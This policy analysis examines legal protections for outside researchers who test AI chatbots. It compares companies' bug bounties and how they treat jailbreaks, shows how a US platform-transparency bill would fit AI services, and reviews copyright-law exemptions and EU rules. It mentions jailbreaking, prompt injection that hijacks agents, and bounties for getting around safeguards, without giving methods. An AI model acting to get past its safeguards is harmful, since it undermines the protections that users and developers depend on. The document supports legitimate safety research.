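In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found it unclear which activities it protected.

Companies' general terms still put testers at risk. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's safeguards.

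Researchers therefore have to look for exceptions in companies' disclosure policies and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The table below draws on the published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and xAI. For Google and Meta, it draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

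| Company | Date of information | What the public bounty covers | How it treats jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Out of scope, but it accepts reports by email |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Security flaws and, in a separate program, hijacked AI agents and some other safety risks | Generally out of scope, except in private campaigns that researchers apply to join |
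| Google | July 2025 | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data and model theft, among others | Excluded |
| Meta | July 2025 | Privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data | Outside the bounty's scope |
| xAI | February 2026 | Security flaws | Refers researchers to its safety team's email address |

Anthropic ties legal protection for researchers to its bounty policy, which also sets what research it will pay for. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks by email, but it does not clearly promise to protect those who do.

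Anthropic has also kept the clause that Longpre and colleagues opposed. It reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone is acting in good faith, though it says it will generally presume good faith if the person follows the rules. It asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until they have its written confirmation, but it sets no deadline for giving it. Under the 2024 proposal, the delay would have been about 90 days. The policy contains no promise about suspended accounts.

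OpenAI welcomes good-faith research on its main policy page, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025), but the page contains no safe harbor. The wording was unchanged in June 2026. The page refers researchers to separate bounty rules for details, so the omission does not show that OpenAI has withdrawn its 2024 promise.

OpenAI has widened the range of safety problems it pays people to report. A program it launched in March 2026 covers attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time.

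Researchers who want to be paid for jailbreaks usually have to apply to a private program. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry safety questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for ways around unreleased safeguards. These programs give researchers explicit permission and sometimes early access, but the company chooses who participates and what they test.

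Company bounties can also leave out the kind of problem Southen studied. In a March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google excluded findings that a product returns apparently copyrighted material and directed them to a separate reporting channel. Google later started a dedicated AI bounty after acknowledging confusion about what it would reward, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

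xAI has taken a similar approach to permission. In a January 2025 policy that it has since replaced, xAI (2025) barred users from getting around its safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had its approval. In its risk management framework that August, xAI (2025) said it might let trusted outside safety auditors make requests that its models would normally refuse. This could help an auditor whom xAI already trusts, but not a critic whom it doesn't.

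The closest match to the 2024 legal proposal is the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, released it in January 2026 as a standard text for its clients to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to exempt it from conflicting terms, not to sue the researcher, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. The definition of research covers more than security flaws, since it includes testing for an "unintended outcome", and the text does not make the company the sole judge of good faith.

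However, it contains no express promise to keep accounts open, and adoption is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research.

### Testers whom the company selects

Companies also commission tests from outsiders. OpenAI vets and selects members of its red-teaming network through an application process, according to CyberScoop. The company decides which members to offer each project to, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

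Invited testers can sometimes examine a model before its release. In that respect their position is closer to PATA's vetted access than to either kind of safe harbor. But under PATA, government agencies would choose the researchers and the platform would have to admit them.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues welcomed invited testing but warned of a conflict of interest when a company selects its own auditors. A tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. An invitation also doesn't protect anyone else. A linguist testing a chatbot in Yoruba without an invitation would still depend on the company's public terms and could lose her account.

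## Whether the bill's terms fit AI systems

In June 2024, three of the researchers who had proposed a safe harbor for AI testing three months earlier asked Congress to write one into PATA. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, published their memo. Klyman and colleagues reported that multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

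The three argue that section 9, the bill's research safe harbor, "likely excludes" generative AI services such as OpenAI's API and Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that offers AI models to other businesses. They want the bill to protect research on these services too.

The memo's plan of action also asks Congress to require Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI to share "basic information about their platforms" with researchers. PATA provides legal protection in section 9 and compels sharing separately, through vetted access. Klyman and colleagues do not say whether vetted access should cover AI companies. They drafted statutory language only for a Defense Department bug bounty, which they wanted to extend from security flaws to unsafe model behavior, and left the wording of any change to PATA to Congress.

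Senator Coons did not adopt their suggestion when he rewrote the safe harbor a year later. His 2025 amendment mentions AI only to exclude certain computer-generated intimate images from the information a researcher may collect.

### Why a chatbot is not a "platform"

The 2022 U.S. Senate bill covers services built around users' content and ads, and ChatGPT now has some of these features. Users can share a conversation through a link, and OpenAI began testing ads in 2026. But people still visit ChatGPT mainly to use a model, so the service probably falls outside the bill's definition. The 2025 amendment drops the reference to ads but still requires a "community forum for user-generated content".

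On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok to reply in a public thread, and a researcher could collect those replies like any other post. But if the researcher put the same question to Grok in its own app, the safe harbor would probably not apply.

Congress could add generative AI services to the definition of "platform", but in the 2022 bill that definition governs the whole act, so the change would also subject AI companies to the requirements for vetted researcher access and an ad archive. A separate definition for section 9 would avoid this. It should probably omit the threshold of 50 million monthly US users, which would exclude many smaller chatbots.

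A safe harbor for AI research would need to cover every company involved in a service. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's model, a researcher who tests it may breach both companies' terms. Protection from lawsuits by the "operator" might stop the bank from suing but still allow OpenAI to sue.

### Testing what a chatbot refuses

Suppose the linguist testing a chatbot in Yoruba writes a program that sends it 5,000 questions and counts how many it refuses to answer. Section 9 covers automated collection from a "user-facing interface". That phrase describes the chatbot's website, but it fits an API less well because an API serves other software.

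The bigger difficulty is that section 9 mainly protects the collection of "publicly available information", while a chatbot writes each answer for one person in a private session. Under the 2025 amendment, the linguist could argue that the answers were public because anyone with an account could ask the same questions. The company could reply that it had opened the service to the public but given the answers only to her.

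Under the 2022 bill, the FTC could settle this by adding chatbot answers to the list of protected information. It would have to find that collecting them did not unduly burden users' privacy, which should be easy when the sessions contain only the linguist's own questions. The 2025 amendment would let the Commerce Department clarify the existing terms but not add categories of information.

Someone who scrapes Facebook copies existing posts, whereas someone who tests a model causes it to produce new material, sometimes by deliberately getting past its safeguards. A company could say it was suing over the prompts, which section 9 does not mention. Congress would therefore have to protect not only saving the answers but also sending the prompts, including prompts meant to produce material that the company's usage policy forbids.

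Finally, section 9 requires that a project not materially burden the platform's technical operation. Answering 5,000 questions takes far more computing power than displaying 5,000 posts, although a tester who pays for API access helps cover the cost. The FTC could accept tests that stay within a company's published usage limits.

### Posing as a child on a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or romantic partner. A reporter might open accounts as imaginary 14-year-olds to learn whether such a chatbot follows its own rules for talking to children.

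Both versions of the safe harbor allow research accounts. The rule against misleading users is easier to follow with a chatbot than on Instagram. The bill defines a user as a person, so a researcher who lies to a chatbot about their age does not mislead a user.

Even so, the reporter needs to save a private conversation, which raises the same problem as the linguist's answers. Some companion services do resemble social media in other ways. On Character.AI, for instance, users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. The safe harbor might cover the public descriptions of those characters, but it would not cover the reporter's chats.

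The 2025 amendment also excludes obscene images. If a chatbot sent one to a reporter posing as a child, the reporter would have no protection for saving it, even though it might be the most serious evidence in the study. Congress could extend the rules on research accounts to conversations with AI and specify how to document such an image without keeping a copy. Removing the exclusion altogether would be a mistake because it would protect people who wanted the images for themselves.

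### Donated chat histories

A psychologist who wants to know how people use chatbots for emotional support could ask volunteers for their past conversations. The 2022 bill covers data that users donate with explicit consent, so it fits this method better than the other two. But the data must belong to a protected category, and a private chat is neither public information nor an ad, so the FTC would have to add donated chats to the protected categories.

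The 2025 amendment would make this harder. It still allows browser extensions, but it does not mention donated data, and it excludes information that a service keeps private by default. Congress would have to restore data donation as a permitted method and state that a user may donate a private conversation.

Volunteers can sometimes avoid the problem by downloading their own history, for example with ChatGPT's export feature, and sending it to the psychologist. The psychologist then doesn't access the company's systems and has much less need for a safe harbor.

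Volunteers who consent to share their chatbot conversations may also reveal information about partners, children and colleagues who have not consented. The 2022 bill requires reasonable measures to protect "the platform's users", which would not include a volunteer's husband if he had never used the chatbot. The 2025 amendment refers to "individual privacy" and restricts publishing information that identifies any individual, so it is a better starting point for AI research.

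Vetted access raises a more serious privacy problem. The 2022 bill prevents researchers from obtaining private messages "between users", but a chatbot is not a user. If Congress simply added AI companies to the bill, the exclusion would not cover people's conversations with chatbots. A company might have to give those conversations to an approved researcher without the users' consent, although the FTC could require the company to remove identifying details. Congress should extend the exclusion to these conversations, perhaps with an exception for people who agree to share them.

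### A request for a model's internals

Some questions require access to the model itself. A computer scientist might want to know why a chatbot refuses a question in one language and answers it in another. Finding out could require examining the model's weights (the numbers it learned during training) or recording its internal calculations as it responds. Section 9 does not help with this kind of research, since ordinary users cannot see the weights or the calculations.

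The bill's terms for vetted access come closer to fitting AI systems. The bill broadly defines the data a researcher can obtain, and its exclusions do not mention weights or source code. But a project must study "activity on a platform", which may not include the workings of a model. The bill also refers to data "in a platform's possession". A company possesses a model's weights, but it has no record of how the model will process a researcher's new questions until someone runs the model on them.

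Congress would therefore have to let approved researchers run experiments on a model, as well as receive data about it. The FTC could require the researchers to work in a secure environment on the company's own computers, so that they never held a copy of the weights. The company could still appeal if it believed access would create a significant security vulnerability. Its argument could be strong, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

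This goes well beyond the "basic information" that Klyman and colleagues requested, and it would require technical expertise from the agencies. The memo names the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for guidance on red teaming, as an agency with relevant authority, but PATA gives it no role.

### Keeping the account open

Klyman and colleagues begin their memo with the threat that companies will ban researchers who expose flaws. But neither the clause they ask Congress to extend nor the 2025 amendment would prevent a ban. A company could still close the linguist's account after her first hundred questions, even if she were immune from a lawsuit.

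Section 4(b), which protects approved researchers' access to data, is a better model. An AI version could let a company suspend a tester only if it reasonably suspected her of breaking the testing rules, and an agency would promptly review the decision.

This would require some form of registration, because a company cannot give special treatment to an account it does not recognize. The 2024 proposal for AI testing included such a system. But registration could spoil the study for the reporter posing as a teenager, because the company might treat the account differently once it knew who was behind it. An outside body could hold the list of research accounts and reveal an entry only after the company suspended that account, which would at least give the reporter a way to get it back.

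Congress would also have to narrow section 4(f), which leaves platforms free to respond to "malicious or deceptive activities". A prompt that tests a safeguard can look just like a malicious one, and a test account that gives a false age is deliberately deceptive. If Congress copied this clause unchanged, companies could use it to justify almost any suspension.

### Would a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

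The most obvious worry is that malicious users would call themselves researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that foreign adversaries will look for flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor would protect only people who follow strict rules. But their claim that "Safety testing does not entail additional safety risks" goes too far, because a researcher who finds a way past a safeguard has created a method that others could use until the company fixes the problem.

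Immunity from lawsuits adds little to that risk, since a company's terms of service are unlikely to deter criminals and the company could still block them. Protection from suspension is riskier because it could keep a dangerous account open. That is a good reason to require registration for account protection but not for legal protection.

Section 9 protects researchers only if they use the information they collect to inform the general public. Read literally, this condition could exclude someone who reports a dangerous flaw privately to the company and waits for a fix before publishing. An AI version should explicitly allow private reports and require them for serious flaws.

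Some tests may produce illegal material. The 2022 bill would bar "any criminal liability" for collecting protected information, which is too broad for AI. If the FTC added everything a model produces to the list of protected information, the clause might protect someone who possessed illegal images. The narrower 2025 amendment avoids this. Congress could require advance permission for the most sensitive tests. The UK government proposed such a system in November 2025. It would let authorized developers and child safety organizations check whether models can produce child sexual abuse images.

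### Trade secrets and free speech

A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers learns little that the company has kept secret. A competitor could still collect answers in bulk to train a rival model, but this would not qualify under section 9 because the purpose would be commercial.

The objection is stronger when a researcher wants access to a model's internals. The confidentiality rules and the FTC's review before publication protect companies fairly well, perhaps too well. If a dangerous flaw comes from how a company trained its model, the FTC might remove the most important finding from the paper. The bill has no exception for secrets that the public has a strong interest in knowing.

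Companies could also argue that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts give the government some room to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In December 2025 xAI brought a similar challenge to a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and also argued that the law took its trade secrets.

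The objection also matters politically. Representative Lori Trahan, who once filed PATA's safe harbor language in the House, discussed proposals for AI legislation with Hendrix in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). She said she would not accept mechanisms "prone to First Amendment challenges".

The forced-speech argument is weak against a legal safe harbor, which prevents a company from suing but does not make it disclose anything. It is stronger against vetted access, although giving existing records to one research team under confidentiality rules is less intrusive than making a company publish its views on hate speech. Account protection falls somewhere in between, since a company might say that making its chatbot keep answering a researcher is forced speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in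 Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree.

### What copyright law and other bills have produced

While lobbying Congress, AI researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans bypassing technical locks. According to Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request. The Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian of Congress on exemptions, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian denied it in October 2024.

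The Office's reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Office considered three common practices to fall outside section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a person can send requests. An exemption would therefore not have solved the researchers' problem. *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (Law360) quotes an official as saying that the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reports that the Office also called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

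A researcher threatened with a section 1201 claim can now cite this reasoning, though a court could reach a different conclusion. The reasoning applies only to section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban could still breach a contract, and a company might argue that it violates the CFAA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably still violates section 1201.

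The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with first comments due on December 7, 2026. Any exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. AI researchers received no exemption in 2024 that they could renew, so they would have to make their full case again.

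Legislators have done more to protect people who work inside AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with Coons as a cosponsor, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or violations of the law. California's SB 53, enacted that September, protects certain employees who work on the risk of catastrophic harm. Neither measure would help the linguist, who doesn't work for the company.

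### Vetted access in the European Union

The European Union already has a system for vetted access under its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data, provided they belong to a research organization and study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's health. A company can object that access would expose trade secrets, which PATA does not allow, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

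The law also requires companies to give qualifying researchers access to public data without this approval process. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, including through terms of service that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping. The European approach therefore relies on a regulator to challenge restrictive terms, whereas section 9 would give researchers their own defense in court.

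Because the Digital Services Act covers search engines, it may reach some chatbots that PATA would not. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Even if the Act did reach ChatGPT, its duties would apply to the search service and its risks, and a researcher could not count on seeing the model's internals. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but it gives outside researchers no right to apply for access.
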